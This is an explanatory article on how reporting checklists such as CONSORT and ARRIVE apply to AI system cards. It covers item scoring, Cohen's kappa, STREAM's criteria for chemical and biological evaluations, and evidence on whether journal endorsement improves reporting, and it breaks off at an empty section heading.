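# Reporting checklists and AI system cards: what CONSORT and ARRIVE show about complete disclosure, and whether automated checkers catch omissions

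## What reporting checklists and system cards are

A reporting guideline is a published minimum list of what a report of a given kind of study must contain, usually with a checklist and a longer document that explains each item. Two well-known guidelines in biomedicine are CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, and ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), which covers experiments on live animals. A system card is the document in which an AI developer describes a model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards at release. Researchers have begun to write similar checklists for system cards, and biomedicine has about thirty years of experience with how such checklists work in practice.

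### CONSORT and ARRIVE

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparator, such as a placebo, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for the treatment, so a difference between them is evidence of the treatment's effect. This reasoning fails if staff could foresee which group a patient would join, or if many patients dropped out of one group and were left out of the analysis. A doctor who reads the paper years later can usually check for these problems only from what it reports, and the same is true for someone reading about an experiment on mice.

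Authors often did not write it. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, gave this as the reason for the original guideline: readers who tried to assess a trial frequently failed, because its authors had not described the methods clearly or fully. A group of scientists and journal editors published the first CONSORT statement in 1996, as Montgomery, Grant and colleagues (2018) recount in *Reporting randomised trials of social and psychological interventions*. Revisions followed in 2001 and in 2010, when the checklist had 25 items. The current version, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30. Among other things, authors must report:

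- who produced the random sequence, and by what method (item 17a). "A computer's random number generator" describes a method; the bare word "randomised" does not.
- what prevented the staff who enrolled patients from knowing the next assignment (item 18). A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back a very sick one.
- how many patients each group lost after randomisation, and why (item 22b). Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist of detailed information*, add that "protocol deviation" is too vague a reason and that authors should give the exact one.

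To prepare the 2025 version, the group surveyed 317 people in three rounds, most of them statisticians and other specialists in research methods, and then presented the results to a meeting of 30 experts. They added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one. The new items cover, for instance, how the researchers looked for harms, how they handled missing data, and what treatment the patients actually received. Two of the rewritten items help readers compare the paper with what was planned. Authors must now state where to find the statistical analysis plan as well as the trial protocol, and they must report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses.

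The checklist covers how a trial is reported, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to measure the trial's quality. If a report discloses that staff could read the allocation list in advance, readers have what they need to know about concealment, but the trial is still weak.

ARRIVE grew out of CONSORT. In *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting*, Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues (2010) argued that incomplete reporting leaves many publications of little use for policy or for clinical and scientific practice, even when the science is sound. In a review of 271 journal articles on animal research, they found that 4% did not give the number of animals anywhere in the methods or results. More than a thousand journals endorsed their 20-item checklist over the next decade, but published papers still followed it inconsistently.

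That disappointment led to ARRIVE 2.0. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) split the list, now 21 items long, into an "Essential 10" that every paper must cover and a "Recommended Set" that journals can add later. This was meant to give editors a list short enough to check. The essential items require authors to describe who knew which animals were in which group at each stage of the experiment, from allocation to data analysis. Authors must also report any animals or data points they left out of the analysis, for each group, and explain why. If they left none out, they must say so, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a paper that never mentions exclusions had none.

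### System cards

Documentation for AI models is newer and looser than reporting checklists. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each machine learning model. The main concern was uneven performance. Commercial face analysis systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and what documentation existed told users very little about such failures. The model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or the conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

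Mitchell and colleagues compared their model card proposal to TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline for prediction models. The proposal was much less strict than CONSORT, though. They offered the sections as suggestions that developers could tailor, accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and did not want the card to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Readers therefore have little basis for calling a card incomplete.

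Developers of frontier models now publish far longer documents, called "model cards", "system cards" or "safety cards". *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists these names and sets out a checklist for one part of the documents, the tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. The card for its successor keeps much the same order, as the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, show.

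The section of the September card on chemical and biological weapons is a fair example of a safety evaluation section. Anthropic begins by defining two threat models. In one, the model gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. In the other, the model replaces the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. The company then lists its tests and states which version of the model it used for each. Several used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores and hidden what the model can do. This choice is a matter of elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

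Some of the tests relied on human judges. Experts in biology and chemistry worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2; one chemist gave a 0, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The automated tests for the first threat model had thresholds:

| Test | Result that Anthropic counts as notable | Score of Mythos 5.1 |
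|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens, with at least one method | All 5 criteria met for 1 of 10 |

Anthropic is not confident that scores on the DNA test reflect real-world success, and it plans to drop the test. It concludes that the model may cross the first threshold, for which it has safeguards in place, and that it does not cross the second. A reader can follow the argument from threat to test to score to decision and disagree at any step, which a trial report is also supposed to allow.

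Developers sometimes publish information about a model outside its system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, covers all of the company's models up to a given date and describes threat models and safeguards in more depth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", but for Gemini 3 Pro the company put its assessment of severe risks in a separate report. Cards also change after release, so anyone judging whether a card is complete first has to decide which documents and versions count.

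### Two senses in which a checklist can predict disclosure

Journals that endorse CONSORT usually do so in their instructions to authors, whether or not anyone checks the manuscripts. A review cited by Hopewell and colleagues found that trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete on most checklist items than those in other journals. Adoption of the checklist therefore predicts more complete disclosure, though Hopewell and colleagues note that this association cannot prove cause and effect.

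A journal can also ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript, noting where in the paper each item appears. The prediction for any single paper is then that a tick beside "method used to generate the random sequence" means the paper reports that method.

A journal's adoption of a checklist can predict fuller disclosure across its papers even if the ticks don't predict what each paper discloses, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of trial reports in endorsing journals describe the random sequence, against 50% elsewhere, and that every author in the endorsing journals ticks the box. Adoption then predicts disclosure, but the tick adds no information, because a reader who sees it still faces a 30% chance that the description is missing. Or suppose that authors fill in the form accurately but report no more than authors at other journals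 do. Readers can then rely on the ticks to know what each paper reports, although adopting the checklist has not improved disclosure.

For system cards, the first sense concerns whether developers who sign up to a standard publish fuller cards than other developers. The second concerns whether a regulator or journalist can rely on a completed form instead of reading 200 pages.

### Missing items and undisclosed facts

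A missing item is a checklist item that applies to a document but is not adequately reported in it. If a paper describes a trial as randomised but never describes the randomisation sequence, anyone who reads it with the checklist at hand can find the gap. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from the card for OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had made the questions in ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test, open-ended. The card mentions this change but, according to McCaslin and colleagues, does not clearly explain how the test was modified. Anthropic had also modified the virology test in the table above, but it printed the scores of two older models on both the old and the new version, so readers can see how little the change mattered.

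An undisclosed fact is a test, result or change that a document omits and that readers could not discover from the text alone. In a trial, it might be an outcome that the researchers measured but dropped from the paper because they did not like it. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before it left the market, while many patients ran a substantial cardiovascular risk.

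A fact can go undisclosed without anyone intending to hide it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 with results on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the figures because it had run the test with a wrong configuration. Until then, readers had only the wrong figures, and OpenAI may not have known of the error either. The entry in the card's change log does not describe the misconfiguration, but this omission is visible because readers now know that something went wrong and can ask what it was.

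The distinction limits what automated checkers can detect. These checkers are programs, now usually built on a large language model, that read a document and list which checklist items it reports. Two developers could publish identical cards with three test results, even though one ran only those three tests and the other ran five and left out the two that went badly. Any checker or human expert who sees only the cards must judge them the same. Telling them apart requires a second source, such as a plan written before the tests, a log of the test runs or an account from someone who was there.

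A guideline's wording can slightly change which omissions a checker can catch. ARRIVE requires authors who excluded no animals to say so, so a checker can flag any paper that never mentions exclusions. Authors who did exclude animals must then either report it or write something false. A checker will still accept the false statement, but publishing one is riskier for authors than leaving the information out.

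People who judge system cards or write the rules for them need to know how much a completed checklist or a clean result from a checker should raise their confidence that the developer has disclosed what matters. That depends on how many omissions each one fails to catch, and on whether any source outside the card can reveal the undisclosed facts.

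## Turning a guideline into items that can be scored

A single line of a guideline often covers several facts. One line of the original ARRIVE checklist, on animal husbandry, covers the breeding programme, light cycle, temperature, food, access to food and water, cage enrichment and, for fish, water quality. If a paper gives only the temperature and light cycle, one reader may count the line as reported and another may count it as missing, without either misreading the guideline. Scoring papers in a way that others can repeat requires first splitting such lines into narrower questions and deciding how to combine the answers.

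### ARRIVE as a set of questions

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, turned the whole of ARRIVE into items that could be scored. Their trial, IICARus, scored 672 manuscripts accepted by the journal PLOS ONE to test whether papers become more complete when a journal asks authors for a filled-in checklist. For the most part, the request did not make the papers more complete.

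The team split the 20 items of the ARRIVE checklist into 38 subitems, and the subitems into 108 questions. Two questions only sorted the papers, for instance by species. The team later dropped another six because a paper could comply with ARRIVE without answering them, which left 100. Some questions applied only to certain papers, so a reader scoring a study of rats skipped the questions about fish.

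The readers were researchers and students, many of whom the team recruited through social media and its own networks, so it trained them first. It prepared ten papers with "gold standard" answers and an explanation for each. To qualify, an outside volunteer had to match at least 80% of the answers on three training papers in a row. The volunteer also had to match every answer on randomisation, blinding, the sample size calculation and excluded animals, which bear heavily on whether a result can be trusted. Of the 360 people who registered, 47 finished the training and 42 went on to score at least one manuscript.

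Two people then read each manuscript without seeing each other's answers or knowing whether the journal had asked the authors for a checklist. A third person looked at both sets of answers and settled any differences. Despite their training, the first two readers agreed on at least 80% of the questions in only 72% of the manuscripts.

### Cohen's kappa

Percentages like these can flatter the readers, because two people who answer yes or no will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of papers on which two readers give the same answer, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Then

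κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means the readers always agree, 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

When few papers report an item, two readers can agree on most papers and still have a low kappa. Suppose each reader answers "yes" for 10 papers out of 100, and their answers match on 82 papers. By chance, both would say yes on 1% of the papers (10% × 10%) and both would say no on 81% (90% × 90%). Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0. If each reader had said yes for 50 papers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 82 matching answers would give a kappa of 0.64.

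In IICARus, kappa was highest (0.90) for whether the title names the species and lowest (−0.03) for whether the authors explicitly specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one data point, such as an animal, a litter or a cell.

The low kappa does not seem to be due to rarity, since about 44% of the manuscripts met the subitem on the unit of analysis in the final scores. With answers split that evenly, a kappa near zero suggests that the two readers agreed on only about half of the papers. The word "explicitly" may have caused the disagreement. If a figure legend gives "n = 8", one reader may assume this means eight mice, while another may want the paper to say so. Readers don't have to make this kind of judgement when they check a title for a species name.

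A verdict of "missing" on the unit of analysis therefore depended largely on who read the paper. Someone who finds a question like this in a checklist can reword it, add examples of text that passes and text that fails, or drop it. Hair and colleagues recommend that guideline developers refine the content, generally prefer fewer items, and work to improve agreement between assessors.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

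McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, their checklist for chemical and biological tests in system cards, so that outsiders could score cards with it. They chose narrow questions, such as whether a card states that someone reviewed the answer key independently, over broad ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. The three lead authors each drafted a version, merged the drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people then scored two published cards with a near-final version, and the team clarified wording that had caused trouble. They reported no kappa or other measure of agreement among the five, so users of STREAM cannot tell which criteria people score consistently, as they do the species question, and which they don't, as with the unit of analysis.

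The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a reader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The score that would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions in the test |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model that the developer tested |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs behind it |
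| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the developer's conclusion |

A reader applies the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and can apply the last group once to the whole set of tests. Not all 28 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. Six of the nine criteria on test construction concern the grading of open-ended answers. Three of these apply if people did the grading and three if a model did, so none of the six applies to a multiple-choice test. In the baseline group, three criteria apply if the card compares the model with people, and two if it does not. As a result, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 22 apply to a test with open-ended answers, a model as grader and no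 human baseline.

For each criterion, the standard lists a "minimum" and further details for "full credit". A card earns one point for all of the minimum plus all or most of the further details, half a point for the minimum alone, and zero if it lacks most of the listed information. These definitions don't cover a card that gives most of the information but lacks one part of the minimum. A scoring team should decide how to score such cards before it starts.

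### One criterion in full: who the human baseline was

Many cards compare a model with experts, as Anthropic's does on the virology test. The significance of beating the experts' average depends on who the experts were, and the term "expert" is loosely defined. STREAM therefore has a criterion on the people who make up a human baseline.

The minimum is the number of participants and, if the card calls them experts, their field and their education or relevant experience. If the card does not call them experts, it must say what kind of people they were, such as novices, and something about their qualifications. For full credit, the card must also describe how the evaluators recruited them and, where applicable, anything about the recruitment that could have biased the sample. Three invented passages would score as follows:

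| Passage in the card | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 58%, above the expert average of 40%." | 0 | The number of experts and their field are missing |
| "Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 40%." | 0.5 | The minimum is there, but nothing on recruitment |
| "Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 40%. We found them through a professional society, and ten work at the same institute." | 1 | The passage covers recruitment and a possible bias |

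If the last card had left out the shared institute, a reader would still have given it the full point, because nothing in the text would have suggested that anything was missing. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limitation. Several of their requirements hold only "where applicable", and they note that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. Some of their other requirements avoid the problem as ARRIVE does for excluded animals, by requiring an explicit answer either way. For instance, if a model graded the answers, the developer must state on the card whether anyone checked its grades.

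Two more criteria apply to human baselines. One covers the participants' scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any important difference between their test and the model's. The other covers how much time participants had, how much of it they used, what resources were allowed, and how the evaluators motivated them. Testing conditions matter because tired or poorly paid participants produce a low baseline, and a model that beats it may look more dangerous than it is.

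STREAM requires all of this to appear in the card itself. If the human scores appear only in a paper by the test's creators, the card gets no credit. This rule is strict on developers who spread information over several documents, but readers don't have to search for it and two scorers work from the same text. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing points if an independent body has seen them and attests to them.

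### What other proposals add

STREAM covers how a test works and what its results mean, but has little on the position of the people who ran it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) want reports to include who carried out an evaluation, how the developer chose and paid them, what conflicts of interest they had, whether a contract restricted what they could publish, and how much access, time and computing power they got. They also want reports to list "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a model or its use after which the results no longer hold. They score a report 0, 1 or 2 on each of three principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) and six kinds of information. The score measures only reporting, so an evaluator who reports that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets the full 2 for review.

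*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compact summary for general-purpose models. The summary lists the languages and the types of input and output that the developer tested, which can be fewer than those the model supports. It also has a place for risk assessments by outsiders, with a link to each. The paper recommends that developers make the summary easy to find wherever people get the model, and that they provide a procedure for challenging its claims, with deadlines for a reply. In the paper's three example cards, "N.A" means that the information was not publicly available, but readers could easily take it to mean "not applicable". A scorer needs separate codes for the two, since only unavailable information lowers a completeness score.

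A third design, with a confusingly similar name, is the website that Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe in *EVALUATION CARDS*. It collects test results from many sources and shows what is missing from each. For every benchmark (a standard test), the software calculates a completeness score from 0 to 1 over 28 fields, which are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria. It also shows whether a result came from the developer or an outsider, and flags cases where reported scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, which no one could do from a single card. Reuel and colleagues set no pass mark and give no grades, because they want to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard. They based the fields on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. The two people who sorted the recommendations agreed well, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895, but this doesn't show how well people would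 agree on whether a card follows them.

### From answers to a score

After answering every question, readers still need a rule for combining the answers, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the answers.

The harshest scoring rule passes a manuscript only if it meets every item that applies. IICARus used this rule for its main outcome, with a list of 38 subitems, and none of the 672 manuscripts passed. The median manuscript met between 37% and 40% of the subitems that applied, which this rule doesn't show. The rule also gets harsher as the list grows. If authors report each item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, they complete a list of 20 items 36% of the time and a list of 38 items only 14% of the time. A single mistake by a reader can also turn a pass into a fail.

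Requiring full compliance can still be justified when every item is essential. McCaslin and colleagues hold that independent scrutiny needs all the information in STREAM, so they consider a card insufficient unless it fully satisfies every criterion. (They write "all 28", which must mean all that apply to a given test.) They kept half points to recognise developers who disclose something useful but incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three published cards with STREAM.

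A single item can also be all-or-nothing if it combines several requirements. One ARRIVE subitem covers both randomisation and blinding. Among manuscripts in the IICARus control group, for which the journal had not asked for a checklist, 29% reported whether animals were assigned at random and 19% reported blinded assessment of the results, but only 8% met the whole subitem. Someone who saw only the 8% would think that manuscripts report randomisation far less often than they do.

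A score also depends on how the scorer treats items that do not apply. Suppose a card's only test is multiple choice with a human baseline, so that 20 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply, and the card satisfies 14 of them. It scores 70% if the scorer leaves out the other eight criteria, 50% if the scorer counts them as missing, and 79% if the scorer counts them as satisfied. Hair and colleagues sensibly left inapplicable questions out, but the score then depends on their decision about which questions apply. Leaving items out can also raise the score of a developer who discloses less. STREAM's test-by-test scores cover only the tests that a card reports, so removing a badly documented test raises the average.

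Partial credit makes a verdict less harsh but also less clear. A card with ten half points has the same total as one with five full points and five zeros, although the first gives basic information on every item and the second may omit elicitation entirely. The criteria for half a point also differ between schemes. STREAM requires a fixed set of facts, whereas a middle score in the scheme by Staufer and colleagues stands for "minimal" reporting, which leaves more to the reader's judgement.

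A score also depends on how the items are weighted. If they all count equally, naming the species in the title counts as much as explaining how the researchers handled missing animals. A scheme that doesn't mention weights still gives a topic a larger share of the total when it splits that topic into more items. STREAM has nine criteria on test construction and three on elicitation, but poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe even when the questions are well constructed.

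Explicit weights let readers dispute such choices, but someone has to justify the numbers. A simpler option is to name a few critical items and require all of them. In a secondary analysis, Hair and colleagues required the four topics on which they had trained their readers most strictly. Eight of the 672 manuscripts reported all four.

### One card under three rules

Imagine a card with one multiple-choice test and a human baseline, so that 20 criteria apply. Two readers have agreed on these results:

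| Group | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Test construction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model elicitation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model performance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline performance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Results interpretation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a regulator accepts cards that score at least 70%, unless the rule demands completeness:

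| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicable criterion fully satisfied | 13 of 20 | Incomplete |
| Equal weights, half points for partial reporting | (13 + 2) / 20 = 75% | Accepted |
| The same, but elicitation counts three times | (14.5 + 1.5) / 26 = 62% | Rejected |

In the last row, the 17 criteria outside elicitation contribute 14.5 points. The three on elicitation contribute 1.5 out of a possible 9.

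A second card could have the same totals, 13, 4 and 3, but with all its gaps outside elicitation. It would also score 75% under equal weights. Tripling the weight on elicitation would raise its score to 81% and lower the first card's to 62%. A regulator who sees only the 75% cannot tell the two cards apart, so a published score should come with the result for each criterion.

The example also shows how easily someone could pick a rule to suit a favoured developer. Hair and colleagues guarded against this kind of bias by publishing their analysis plan and dropping the six surplus questions before they knew which manuscripts belonged to which group. People who score system cards can hardly avoid knowing which company wrote each one, so it is more important for them to publish the questions, weights and pass mark before they start reading.

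## How far journal adoption improves reporting

Researchers have often used checklist scores to compare journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not, but they have rarely done this for other guidelines. Trial reports in endorsing journals are more complete, most clearly on how researchers assigned patients to groups. Even so, more than half of the reports in endorsing journals omit part of that description. It is much less certain how much of the difference between journals is due to endorsement.

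### What endorsement asks of authors

Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, read the instructions to authors of 559 journals from 11 prominent publishers. They looked for CONSORT, ARRIVE and the guidelines for systematic reviews (PRISMA), trial protocols (SPIRIT) and case reports (CARE). In all, 410 journals (73%) mentioned at least one of the five. Most of these guidelines also keep a public list of journals that endorse them, and the lists often disagree with the instructions:

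| Guideline | Journals that mention it in their instructions | Journals on the guideline's own list | Listed journals that also mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | 287 (51%) | 90 (16%) | 73 of 90 |
| PRISMA | 250 (45%) | 47 (8%) | 10 of 47 |
| ARRIVE | 216 (39%) | 124 (22%) | 76 of 124 |
| SPIRIT | 152 (27%) | 51 (9%) | 39 of 51 |
| CARE | 126 (23%) | No list | – |

A journal that publishes no animal experiments has no reason to mention ARRIVE, so the percentages understate support among the journals each guideline applies to. The last column is harder to excuse, because 41 journals from the publisher BMC were on ARRIVE's list of endorsers and only 5 of them mentioned ARRIVE in their instructions. Authors preparing manuscripts for the other 36 would not have learned from the instructions that the journal supported the guideline.

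A journal that mentions CONSORT in its instructions may only suggest using it, or may make it a condition of submission. Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, studied 168 widely cited medical journals in 2014. They found that 63% mentioned CONSORT in their instructions, up from 38% in 2007 and 22% in 2003. Of the 106 journals that mentioned it, 44 required authors to use it, 56 recommended it and 6 were unclear. Only 38 required a completed checklist, less than a quarter of all the journals surveyed.

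Kidney journals' policies cover the same range. According to *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, *Kidney International* requires that authors "must adhere" to CONSORT and upload the checklist, while two other leading journals "encourage" authors to comply. Of the vasculitis trials in that review, three mentioned adherence to CONSORT and one included the completed checklist.

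### The Cochrane review of CONSORT

The main evidence on endorsement comes from *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a Cochrane systematic review. It combined 50 studies that had scored published trials, 16,604 in all, on items from CONSORT. A journal counted as an endorser if it recommended or required CONSORT in its instructions, supported it in an editorial, or asked authors for a checklist or flow diagram.

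The team could compare endorsing with non-endorsing journals in 29 evaluations, and endorsing journals before and after endorsement in 11. A third, looser comparison was between trials from before and after the publication of CONSORT, regardless of the journal's policy. Each comparison covered 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more detailed questions about blinding, and a total score. The team counted items that an evaluation had rated as partly reported as inadequate.

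They expressed most results as a risk ratio, which is the share of trials that adequately report an item in endorsing journals divided by the share in non-endorsing journals. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because the evaluations were weak, the team decided after the fact to use 99% confidence intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% ones. These are some of the results for endorsing against non-endorsing journals:

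| Item | Risk ratio (99% interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment (how staff were kept from foreseeing the next assignment) | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
| How the authors chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
| Number of patients in each analysis | 1.23 (0.98 to 1.55) | 2,145 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
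| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
| Which patients were eligible | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes, but the confidence interval excluded no difference for only five: four of the items above and the total score, which was higher by about two thirds of a standard deviation. A ratio can be small because non-endorsing journals already report the item well, not because endorsement failed. If 95% of their trials describe an item, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05, so large ratios are possible only for items that authors often omit.

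Large ratios can make reporting look better than it is. The ratio for allocation concealment is 1.81, but only 393 of 876 trials (45%) in endorsing journals reported this item, compared with 329 of 1,520 (22%) in other journals. (Dividing one percentage by the other gives about 2.1. The pooled ratio is lower because it combines the ratios from separate evaluations instead of adding up all the trials.) More than half of the trials in endorsing journals therefore still omitted the item. Shamseer and colleagues make the same point and conclude that a sentence in the instructions is probably not enough.

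The before-and-after comparison had less data but gave similar results. After endorsement, 76% of trials fully reported how many patients each analysis included, compared with 38% before. Reporting of adverse events also improved, with a ratio of 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73). The ratio for the random sequence was 1.46, but its interval ran from 0.99 to 2.16. In one evaluation of 75 trials, however, authors were much less likely after endorsement to report whether the people giving the treatment were blinded (0.26, 0.09 to 0.73). One small evaluation among so many comparisons could easily be a chance result, but it does not fit well with the team's statement that no evidence suggests endorsement makes reporting worse.

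In a shorter account of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), Turner and colleagues argue that endorsement has been a weak intervention because journals do not tell authors clearly what they expect. The team could not find out which journals checked manuscripts against CONSORT, since few describe their editorial procedures online. The ratios therefore combine journals that may have enforced the guideline with journals that only mentioned it. Three of the five writers also lead the CONSORT group, so they had a stake in a favourable result, although they are blunt about how incomplete trial reports remain.

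### Guidelines other than CONSORT

Few reporting guidelines have been studied as much as CONSORT. Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014), in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals’ endorsement*, searched for similar evaluations of 101 other guidelines and found them for only nine, which did not include ARRIVE. They could analyse the data for seven guidelines, and almost no item showed a statistically significant difference between endorsing and non-endorsing journals.

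Endorsement may still have had an effect that these comparisons were too small to detect. Half of the item-by-item comparisons between journals included 85 papers or fewer. Suppose 60% of 43 papers in endorsing journals report an item, against 40% of 42 papers elsewhere. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 99% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +47, so even an improvement of that size would not be statistically significant. The before-and-after comparisons were smaller still, with a median of 20 papers. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say whether endorsement of these guidelines is associated with fuller reporting.

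### Why the comparisons cannot show cause

Reporting has improved over the years in journals of every kind, so a before-and-after comparison can show improvement even if adopting a checklist had no effect. *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) collected the judgements Cochrane reviewers had made on 20,920 trials in 3,136 journals. Reviewers rate a trial's risk of bias as "unclear" when the report gives too little information to judge it, so the share of unclear ratings is a rough measure of missing items. Between 1986–1990 and 2011–2014, that share fell from 69.1% to 31.2% for generation of the random sequence and from 70.1% to 44.6% for allocation concealment. Some reviewers had asked trial investigators for missing details, so the published reports may have been less complete than these figures suggest.

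A larger analysis, *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials*, used software to classify sentences by CONSORT item and also found improvement. For example, the share of reports that described the treatment rose from 79.1% in 1966–1990 to 87.5% in 2010–2018.

A trend like this can mislead. Suppose the share of trials reporting some item rises by two percentage points a year in all journals. One journal endorses CONSORT in 2001, and a researcher compares its trials from 1998 with those from 2004. The researcher will find a 12-point improvement even if the endorsement changed nothing. In a real case, one evaluation in the Cochrane review followed three journals that adopted CONSORT and one that did not. Unclear reporting of allocation concealment became less common in all four. Among the adopters, it fell by 22 percentage points from 61%, a statistically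 significant decline.

Comparing different journals over the same period removes most of this problem but introduces another, because the journals that endorse CONSORT may be better in other ways. Dechartres and colleagues found unclear allocation concealment in 38.0% of trials in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 10, against 73.4% in journals with no impact factor. This 35-point gap is wider than the 23-point gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals in the Cochrane review. Leading journals can afford to employ methodologists and can reject badly reported trials, and they also seem to endorse CONSORT more often. In 2014, 63% of the high-impact journals endorsed it, compared with only 14.8% of 88 addiction journals in a 2019 survey.

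In *Using the CONSORT statement to evaluate the completeness of reporting*, Vassar, Jellison and colleagues (2019) scored 394 addiction trials from 2013 to 2017 and found that trials in endorsing journals reported 4.5 more of the 31 items than the rest. They had planned a regression to separate the effects of endorsement, journal and funding, but abandoned it, partly because the journal and its policy were too closely linked. Trials in *Addiction* averaged 24.8 items, while those in all the other journals averaged about 18. *Addiction* endorses CONSORT, but it also gives authors detailed directions and encourages them to run their manuscripts through an automated checker. Its high score could come from any of these policies, or from the kind of researcher who publishes there.

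Some studies adjust for other differences. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements*, a survey of small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement, adjusted for features such as funding and the type of treatment. Trials in journals that mandated CONSORT scored 1.43 percentage points lower than others (95% interval −7.86 to 4.99). The difference among the addiction trials was equivalent to about 15 points, well outside this interval. Preliminary trials in one branch of surgery may not be typical, but the result shows that trials in journals that mandate CONSORT do not always have a large advantage. In the older evidence, only 4 of the 53 publications in the Cochrane review reported adjusting for possible confounders, the outside factors that could explain a difference.

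The bias may not always favour endorsement. Authors who send a trial to a non-endorsing journal may still follow CONSORT, which is free to use, or may have written the paper for an endorsing journal that rejected it. Turner and colleagues also counted some journals as endorsers when they could not establish the date of endorsement, which would tend to shrink the difference. The 23-point gap in allocation concealment is therefore a fair guide to how reporting differs between the two kinds of journal, but a poor estimate of how much a journal would gain by endorsing CONSORT. Estimating that gain requires an experiment, and none of the 50 evaluations was one. Researchers have since run randomised trials of stricter policies, such as the IICARus trial of mandatory ARRIVE checklists.

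### What authors still leave out

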